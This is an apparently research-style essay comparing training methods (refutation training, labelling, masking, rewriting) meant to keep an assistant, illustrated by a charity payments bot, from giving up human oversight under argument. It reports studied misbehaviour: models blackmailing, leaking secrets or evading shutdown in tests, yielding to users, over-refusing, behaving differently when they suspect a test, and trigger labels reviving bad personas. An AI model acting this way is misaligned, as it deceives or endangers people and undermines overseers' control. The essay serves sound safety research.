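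The model trained only to resist accepted 1.22% of valid corrections on safety questions. That is a bad tradeoff in most uses, and a worse one when the training is meant to protect human oversight, which consists partly of people's ability to correct a system. A relief assistant with this training might keep the approval step despite every argument for dropping it, but also ignore a staff member who says it is paying the wrong account.

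Balanced training worked much less well on knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned about 74% of its right answers. This may be because a model can often judge a safety answer by what it would allow, however good the argument for it sounds. On a question about law or chemistry, a model that gets 37% right has little knowledge to check an argument against. The approval step seems more like a safety question, because the assistant can see what the user wants it to do without deciding whether approvers are worth their cost.

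The charity's training data would still need a different rule for when the model should yield to a user. DuET-PD rewards a model for moving toward the true answer, while the relief assistant has to consider who has the authority to decide. It should wait for approval even when a user argues well for skipping it, but if the same user points out that a family appears twice in the batch, it should correct the list before asking for approval. It should send the payments if the charity itself cancels the approval step, but check with the charity first if a user merely reports the cancellation.

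### Training from a written specification

*SIGMA* builds this kind of contrast into its data. It trains Qwen 3.6-27B, which starts from the specification, writes its own training tasks, grades its answers and learns from the best ones.

The tasks come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether somebody has authorized an action, so that the right reply to one is wrong for the other. A model therefore can't do well on both by always refusing or always complying. In the charity example, one prompt could include a real cancellation of the approval step, and the other could include only an unsupported claim that the charity had cancelled it.

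The researchers supplied 12 subject areas and three sources of danger: a malicious user, misleading material in the model's environment, and a model with bad aims of its own. From these, Qwen produced 935 starting scenarios and eventually 7,137 pairs of tasks, each task with its own marking criteria. Qwen then checked every pair against the specification and rejected a pair if its own sample answers to both tasks met all the criteria. This filter keeps the training on cases the model still gets wrong, which serves the same purpose as threat in McGuire's inoculation theory.

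For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each task with the specification in its prompt. From the answers that Qwen judged to satisfy the whole specification, the researchers chose the one that met the most task criteria. They then trained Qwen to give that answer, with its reasoning, without the specification in the prompt. The aim is for the model to behave as if the specification were still there.

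A second version used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} \times R_{\text{spec}},$$

where $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of the task's criteria that a reply meets and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the share of the specification's eight sections that it respects. A reply that meets four of five criteria and respects seven sections scores $0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.70$. Because the two shares multiply, a good score on one can't make up for a zero on the other. Training on either alone worked less well. With the specification reward by itself, Qwen carried out harmful requests slightly more than before training, and with the task criteria by themselves, it hardly improved on the Agentic Misalignment test.

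| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Instrumental convergence (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Harmful requests carried out (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Harmless requests carried out (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Right answer after a user's challenge (higher is better) | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

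Agentic Misalignment puts the model in charge of a company's email when it is about to be replaced, and measures how often it blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets somebody die. Instrumental convergence is the share of scenarios in which a judge finds the model pursuing aims such as evading shutdown. The blackmail rate fell from 92.3% to 9.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The improvement carried over to longer tasks with tools, even though the training data consisted only of single questions and answers.

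These are large effects on behaviour closely related to human oversight, but neither test involves sustained argument. In the email scenario, for example, nobody argues at length that blackmail would be justified. The closest case is in the last row of the table, where a user disputes a factual answer. That score improved by only about two points. It started at 84.2%, so it had less room to improve, but it is little evidence that this training would still work in a long debate about approvers.

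With its reasoning switched off, the untrained model scored 17.1 on instrumental convergence, better than the trained model with reasoning, because it refused more often. A lower score can therefore come from more refusals, and a relief assistant that refused to discuss approvals would not be very useful.

The gains on Agentic Misalignment depended heavily on reasoning. Without it, the fine-tuned model's rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, still well below the untrained model's 84.0%, also without reasoning. If the charity turned reasoning off to save money, it could lose much of the training's benefit.

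*SIGMA* includes an excerpt of the fine-tuned model's reasoning in which it quotes the specification on compelling arguments, which is the lesson the developer wants it to learn. But the model also identifies the prompt as a classic attempt to break its rules. The prompt had told it to avoid ethical considerations and achieve its goal at all costs, which an impatient aid worker would not do. If the model's behaviour depends on recognising an attack, it may not appear when a sincere person makes a good point.

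The scenarios in Agentic Misalignment also cover only a few kinds of failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four others in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. And the result comes from one model after one round of training. If Qwen misinterpreted its specification, the tasks, criteria and rewards it wrote would all share the mistake.

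### Teaching the reasons

*SIGMA* draws on two earlier projects about explaining good behaviour to models as well as demonstrating it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in scenarios that offered it a tempting, unethical way to reach a goal.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then added instructions that led the model writing the transcripts to discuss its values and ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%. These discussions appeared in the visible replies because none of the data contained hidden reasoning.

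In the relief conversation, the weaker kind of data would be a reply consisting only of "I'll wait for approval". Training on thousands of these replies might teach the assistant to wait in payment conversations that look like the training data, but have little effect on its behaviour in other conversations. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios that resembled their test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of audits.

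Their most efficient dataset was the set of advice chats mentioned earlier, in which the *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, even though the chats were very different from the test. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. Misalignment was 19% when they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution.

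The charity's developer could write similar conversations, such as one in which a field worker asks whether to sign for an absent colleague so that a lorry can leave before dark. The assistant would take the urgency seriously, explain what the second signature protects and help find someone who can provide it. The conversation involves no payment tool or AI safeguard, but the reason for keeping the check is the same.

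Giving reasons is compatible with holding firm without a rebuttal, because the assistant can explain why it is keeping the approval step without answering the user's latest point. The assistant that can't fault the argument can still say that the decision belongs to the charity. It could add that it may be wrong in ways it can't detect. Both reasons hold however well the user argues. The replies to avoid are those that give no reason at all, or whose only reason is a rebuttal.

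Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, which together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned about AI from general text, including a lot of science fiction. Training on stories in which an AI keeps an inconvenient safeguard could change what the model relies on.

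The other project is *Model Spec Midtraining* by Chloe Li and colleagues (2026), the source of *SIGMA*'s safety principles. According to *SIGMA*, they trained models on documents that explain the reasons behind a specification before giving them the usual assistant training, and found that the models then behaved well even in situations the assistant training didn't cover.

*SIGMA* tested how much the explanations in its specification contributed. Reducing the document to a list of titles, such as "Do not use ends-justify-means rationalization", weakened the effect. But a version that replaced the explanations with long lists of detailed rules did about as well as the original. So the benefit may come partly from detail, whether or not the detail consists of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point, because they compared replies in which the assistant's actions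 were equally good and the main difference was what it said about them.

A specification with only the safety and ethics chapters reduced misalignment most, but the model then completed fewer harmless tasks, scoring 66.8 compared with 76.6 for the untrained model. Training that used only misleading arguments also made the model firmer but less useful.

### Rewarding good arguments

A developer might hope to skip the specification and train the assistant to argue well, assuming that a model that argues better will also judge better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested this assumption on moral dilemmas with a small model, Gemma-4 4B.

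The training used 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each a conflict between two duties. A logic solver confirmed that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both. Gemma wrote eight answers at a time to each dilemma, arguing from an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair of answers for quality, and training rewarded the winners. On a separate set of arguments written by people, Gemma's choice matched the human preference 78.5% of the time when it picked the same argument in both orders of presentation.

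The trained model became more decisive. On difficult dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its advice about everyday conflicts became far less evasive, and it used words like "must" and "should" much more often.

The model's judgement did not improve after training. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy on a test of identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

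De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to start from is the one in the prompt. The relief user offers such a premise by presenting the choice as one between feeding families and following a procedural step. An assistant that had learned to argue decisively from that premise could write a firm, polished case for sending the money.

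The experiment covers one small model, with a single training run for each version, and some of the changes are only a few points. Its reward also didn't require a particular conclusion, whereas refutation training usually fixes the conclusion in advance. The result is therefore most relevant to a developer who uses reinforcement learning and scores the assistant on how persuasive its rebuttals are. Under that reward, "I can't fault your argument" would score lower than a confident, false rebuttal, even when it was true and the money had not been moved.

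The developer could avoid this by grading the payment record together with the reply. If the assistant sent the batch without approval, the score would be zero, just as *SIGMA*'s multiplied reward is zero when one factor is zero. If the assistant waited for approval, the grader would check whether the reply was honest about the strength of the user's argument and whether somebody at the charity received it.

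## Comparing and combining the two approaches

Refutation training can reuse the user's side of a transcript in which the model gives up human oversight, without the part where the model gives in. A developer therefore needs a separate reason to keep that part.

### What a yielding transcript can teach

The relief transcript is useful partly because it is long. For forty turns the assistant keeps track of which batches have gone out and which families are still waiting, and short examples don't teach that. *AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in the training data for AI agents. Developers usually keep only solutions that pass a check, and those that pass at the first attempt are the easiest to collect, so long stretches of trying and revising are left out. The paper's own dataset keeps whole runs of several hours, including failed attempts, as long as the final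 result is good.

The assistant also listens to criticism and changes its plan, which is what the charity wants when a field worker spots a wrong account number. But in the relief transcript, the assistant makes a change it had no authority to make. Conversations in which users correct real mistakes teach the same openness without showing an unauthorized change, and payment logs should contain plenty of them.

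*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* points out that developers can't always find mixed data, and that removing it can make the model lose skills. The loss of skills is a reason to consider labelling the data instead. The difficulty of finding the data is a weaker reason, because developers also have to find it to label it.

### Deleting, masking or rewriting

Deletion takes little effort and can't teach the model to treat a label as a trigger, but it may not remove the habit. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred reply and a rejected one. It found that the models that wrote the replies could pass on sycophancy through data that looked neutral, and it recommends taking both replies from models that are about equally sycophantic. Its evidence covers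 two model families and factual multiple-choice questions. Still, a developer who deletes every example of a model giving up oversight could bring some of that behavior back by then training on preference data from models that give in easily.

Another option is to keep the transcript but leave the surrender out of the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens in which the assistant gives in and 1 for the rest of its replies. The model still reads the masked tokens as context, but training doesn't make them more probable.

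Masking is more useful than cutting the transcript short only when useful work follows the point where the model gives up human oversight. For example, a model might make an unapproved payment and then spend twenty turns fixing failed payments. Masking only the unapproved payment keeps those twenty turns for training, but they show an assistant that carries on after breaking a rule and tells nobody. The developer should mask those turns too, or rewrite them so that the assistant first reports what it did.

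Qian and colleagues handle failures in roughly this way. They keep failed attempts in the context but compute the loss only on steps that make progress, such as diagnosing or repairing the failure. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks a wrong first answer and trains the model on the critique and revision that follow. In the relief transcript, the masked reply could agree to skip the approval, and the next reply could take that back before any money moved.

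The results of *AREX-2* are only indirect evidence for this. The trained agent won medals in 81.8% of a set of machine-learning competitions, compared with 68.2% for the untrained model with the same background documents and number of rounds. That comparison can't separate the effect of the masked failures from that of everything else in the data.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on data that included toxic Reddit posts. When they masked the toxic sentences, the model produced significantly less toxic text than one trained on the same posts without masking. It also became better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Deleting the toxic sentences and training on only the harmless ones did not improve this ability.

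Their explanation is that the model has to make sense of a toxic passage to predict the harmless words after it. A relief transcript that ends with a masked surrender has no later words to predict. The user's argument stays in the context, but the model isn't trained on any reply to it.

Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the most toxic words instead of ignoring them, which made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. A penalty would be risky for the charity too, because "I'll send the next batch" is the right reply whenever the approver has said yes.

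Choosing what to mask takes some judgement. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores every token for risk and masks the highest-scoring share across the whole dataset, so many tokens may be masked in a bad example and none in a clean one. A score like this might flag the payment command but miss a polite "That makes sense" four turns earlier.

Rewriting the ending supplies the missing reply, so the transcript shows a model that resists giving up oversight. The current assistant should probably write the new ending. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) generates fresh replies from the model it is training, and warns that stored replies can be stale because a weaker model wrote them and because they follow outdated priorities. An ending by last year's assistant might cite an approval rule that the charity has since changed. The current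 assistant could give in again while writing, so the developer should instruct it to keep the approval step and should check the result.

A more technical option stores what the model learns from flagged transcripts in separate weights, which the developer deletes before deployment. Africa and Holmes tested one such method, Ward and colleagues' GRAFT. After GRAFT training on sycophantic maths examples, OLMo agreed with wrong answers on request 19.7% of the time, about as often as before training. The rate after stratified inoculation was 32.9%. But GRAFT can also delete skills. Gemma solved Python problems correctly 32.3% of the time after GRAFT, compared with 67.0% after stratified inoculation. Africa and Holmes also reported that the Qwen sycophancy runs were faulty.

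For most transcripts in which the assistant gives in, cutting or rewriting the ending looks better than labelling. A label is worth considering when the assistant gives in gradually throughout the conversation, because masking would then remove much of the payment work and rewriting would mean writing a whole new conversation.

### Labels and refutation training side by side

Labeling a bad transcript limits what the model learns from it, but gives the model no example of resisting. Refutation training provides such examples, though any transcripts left in the data in which the model yields can still do harm.

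In the table, "measured" means that researchers have measured the effect for a related behaviour, such as sycophancy or harmful advice. Nobody has measured any of these effects for yielding transcripts. "Inferred" marks a judgement based on related evidence.

| | Labelling | Refutation training |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A way to find the yielding transcripts, and a label that the model will act on (measured) | New endings, with checks on both the reply and the payment record (inferred) |
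| What it teaches by default | Less of the fault than the same data without a label (measured), but no reply to the argument | To hold a position under pressure, though some models barely learn it (measured) |
| Under role-play or manipulation | The fault can return when a prompt resembles the label (measured) | The model should hold if its training included such prompts (inferred) |
| On unfamiliar arguments | The model falls back on what it would have done before (inferred) | Gains carry over to new questions and tasks (measured), and perhaps to new arguments (inferred) |
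| Accepting valid correction | Probably little change, unless the label also asks for openness (inferred) | Can collapse if every training argument is misleading, and mostly survives if some are valid (measured) |
| Cost of classification errors | High when a bad transcript goes unlabelled, low when a clean one gets a label (measured) | High in both directions, since a bad ending teaches yielding and a valid correction treated as an attack teaches stubbornness (inferred) |

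The evidence for the role-play row comes mainly from *Conditional misalignment*, in which a role-play label became a strong trigger for the Hitler persona. Wichers and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they asked their trained models to show the fault. Training with a label made two of the six models more willing to do so. Most of the others showed no significant difference, and the model trained on hostile Reddit replies became less hostile when asked to be mean. The researchers suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions, which is a step toward combining the two approaches.

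The most likely harm from refutation training is that the model learns to ignore valid corrections, as the DuET-PD experiment showed. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found the same danger with another method, which added a vector to Qwen3-4B's activations to make the model keep its answers when a user doubted them. At the strongest setting reported, the rate at which the model abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

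In that experiment the model had to answer without reasoning first, and other results in the paper suggest that the two tendencies diverge when a model can reason. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that training against user pressure improved resistance in scientific question answering while preserving the model's response to valid corrections. Training a model to resist pressure therefore need not make it stubborn, at least on factual questions.

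### Using both

In a combined design, the developer would use each argument in several training conversations. In one, the system prompt contains the label, the user argues that approvers make mistakes, and the assistant sends the batch. In another, the user makes the same argument, but the system prompt contains the charity's ordinary instructions and the assistant waits for approval. The argument alone no longer predicts what the assistant will do.

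Other conversations would cover the prompts that could become triggers. A user might present the argument as a game ("Pretend you're an assistant who trusts me"), and the assistant could play along in words without moving the money. Another user might add flattery and a false deadline, in a conversation where the system prompt includes the charity's warning against manipulation. None of these conversations would have the label, and the assistant would wait for approval in all of them.

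Like refutation training alone, the mix needs valid corrections and real cancellations of the approval step, so that the assistant learns when to change course.

The better the role-play conversations in this mix teach the assistant to resist, the less the label on the other transcripts protects it. In the earlier single-choice example, the assistant sent the money 60% of the time under the label, so each labelled transcript pushed the logit by 0.40. If the role-play conversations teach it to keep the oversight step in any game, it may send the money only 10% of the time under the label. The push would then rise to 0.90, close to the 0.98 of a transcript with no label.

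The developer can reduce this conflict by making the label clearly different from anything a user might write. The label could go in the system prompt and describe a written exercise with no working payment tool, since the users' games come with a working one. The developer could also measure the probability of yielding under the label several times during training, and stop using the labelled transcripts if that probability falls too far.

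Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a trigger. The combined model therefore needs to be tested with the label restored, using the same tests as for a model trained only on labelled transcripts.

Without the labelled transcripts, this design is careful refutation training. The best evidence that the transcripts could add something comes from research on dangerous biology.

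### "Mark, Don't Erase"

Lee, Han and Yun (July 2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, wanted models to refuse dangerous biology questions but still answer harmless ones on nearby subjects. (This Lee is not the author of *Room to Reconsider*.) They first continued a model's pretraining on biology papers, with a special token in front of the more dangerous sentences. Then they fine-tuned it on 2,000 dangerous questions with the token before each answer, 500 of the same questions with refusals and no token, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The service leaves the token out when the model is in use.

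The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions. "Refusals only" used the same refusals and ordinary examples but no dangerous answers. RMU, the unlearning method, is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge from the weights.

| Training | Dangerous questions answered correctly (%) | General and nearby questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.7 |
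| Refusals only | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| Refusals plus marked answers | 17.9 | 74.2 |

Training on refusals alone made the model safest on dangerous questions but much less useful elsewhere. The pattern was similar, though less extreme, when the models wrote out their answers. The model trained on both refused 87.9% of the dangerous questions and 30.1% of harmless virology questions, compared with 94.7% and 48.2% for the model trained only on refusals. The combined training gave the better balance in all five models tested, although for Phi-4 the gap was small compared with the variation between runs.

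Lee and colleagues think the model learns to refuse based more on the answer it would have given than on the topic. To test this, they varied the share of marked answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more of the dangerous knowledge were better at refusing only the dangerous questions, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs.

If the same thing happened with human oversight, an assistant that had practised both endings might learn to refuse to give up oversight without rejecting everything that sounds like criticism of the approval step. It could then keep the step and still listen to a staff member who says the approver's list is out of date. The labelled transcripts would thus remedy the stubbornness that refutation training can cause.

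However, every version with marked answers also had refusals, so the experiment measures only what marked answers add to refusals. It doesn't measure what resisting transcripts would add to labelled ones.

The private token also makes the method safer than an English label. In use, only the service can put the token at the start of the assistant's reply, where it brings the dangerous answers back almost completely. When a user typed it into the question, Qwen refused dangerous questions slightly more often (88.8%, compared with 86.3%). Llama 3.1-8B refused nearly everything, including 99.2% of general questions, which is safe but would make the service useless to anyone who included the token by accident. An English request to role-play lacks this protection because it means much the same thing wherever it appears.

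Dangerous biology also differs from yielding in ways that probably make it an easier case. A question about enhancing a virus is obviously dangerous, and the model has to deal with it only once. Sending money to families is wrong only because nobody has approved it, and the model has to remember that through a long argument. The dangerous facts are also worth keeping in the model because they have legitimate uses in medicine, while a payments assistant has no legitimate use for skill at yielding.

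### An experiment on yielding transcripts

A direct test would train several copies of one model checkpoint on the same ordinary data, except for 1,000 examples that differ between groups.

| Group | Contents of the 1,000 places |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 yielding transcripts |
| Deleted | 1,000 ordinary payment conversations |
| Labelled | 1,000 yielding transcripts with the label |
| Refutation | 1,000 resisting transcripts |
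| Combined | 500 labelled yielding transcripts and 500 resisting ones |
| Half refutation | 500 resisting transcripts and 500 ordinary payment conversations |

The last group is needed because the combined group has only half as many resisting transcripts as the refutation group. If the combined group did worse than the refutation group, the labelled transcripts might be harmful, or the model might have seen too few examples of resisting. Comparing the combined group with the half-refutation group separates these explanations.

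All groups should train for the same number of steps on transcripts of similar length. The "deleted" group gets new ordinary conversations because research on stratified inoculation found that repeating a small clean set could damage a model's writing. If money allows, another group could train on transcripts in which the model gives up human oversight, with the part where it does so masked.

Each group also needs several training runs. In the Hitler experiment, inoculation failed in one copy out of ten. If the true failure rate were 10%, a researcher would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one failure with five copies and a 65% chance with ten.

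In the test conversations, a simulated user would argue for up to twenty turns with an assistant that has a working payment tool connected to a test account. Some arguments should be of kinds absent from the training data. Some conversations should involve other forms of oversight, such as an activity log that slows the assistant down, to test whether the training changed more than how the assistant handles payments.

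The researchers should repeat these conversations with the label restored, with paraphrases of it and its opposite, and with ordinary requests for role-play. The layout of the training data can also become a cue. In one experiment in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, models learned to give risky advice while following formatting instructions. Adding similar instructions to the test questions brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the quarantine token. The charity's batch lists also have a distinctive layout, so the test should include unrelated tasks in that layout.

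The main result should be the payment record. The same paper includes a test in which a customer-service model can copy out its own weights by running a malicious database query, and the test checks for the forbidden action itself. The assistant's words are worth recording too, since they can mislead in either direction. Lee found that OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a doubtful user with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

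The assistant also needs enough room to reply. When Lee made OLMo answer immediately, it never changed an answer, so such a test would have made it look perfectly firm. For Qwen3-4B, a short reply limit mainly hid good behaviour. The model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers after a challenge when limited to 96 tokens, and 43.2% when limited to 1,024. The rate at which it abandoned right answers rose much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

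Lee combines the two rates in a simple rule. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, then its accuracy after a challenge changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is $0.34 \times 0.432 - 0.66 \times 0.136 \approx 0.057$, a gain of 5.7 points. The oversight test should record the same two kinds of change but not add them together, because correcting ten duplicate names doesn't make up for sending one payment without approval.

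The test should therefore include users who are right. Some would point out a wrong account number, and others would deliver a real cancellation of the approval step through the charity's own channel. A group that never sends an unapproved payment but ignores these users has learned to resist users even when they are right.

Models might also suspect that they are being tested and keep the approval step regardless of their training, which would make all the groups look equally good. Or they might drop the step because the scenario seems to invite it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some apparent misalignment to models trying to please the people who study them.

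Training with a role-play label teaches the model to yield when a conversation is only an exercise. Because a test can look like an exercise, this could distort the comparison between groups as well as the overall rates. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, telling the model that it was in "simulation mode" raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 43% after it had been fine-tuned on risky advice, but had no such effect before the fine-tuning.

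In an invented example, the labelled group yields in 2% of conversations it takes to be real and 20% of those it takes to be tests, while the refutation group yields in 6% and 1%. If both groups recognise 80% of the test conversations, the labelled group will yield in 16.4% of them and the refutation group in 2.0%. The researchers would then choose refutation training, although the labelled group would yield less often in real use. The bias could also favour labelled training.

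Researchers can reduce the problem by building the conversations from real payment logs, including their typing errors and half-finished requests. They can also run each argument in two versions, one that looks like an evaluation and one that doesn't, and check whether the gap between versions differs across the groups. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning would help, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* uses sentences such as "I should consider what response the evaluators are looking for" to find the relevant internal features. Similar measurements on the payment conversations could show whether the groups differ in how often they treat the argument as a performance.
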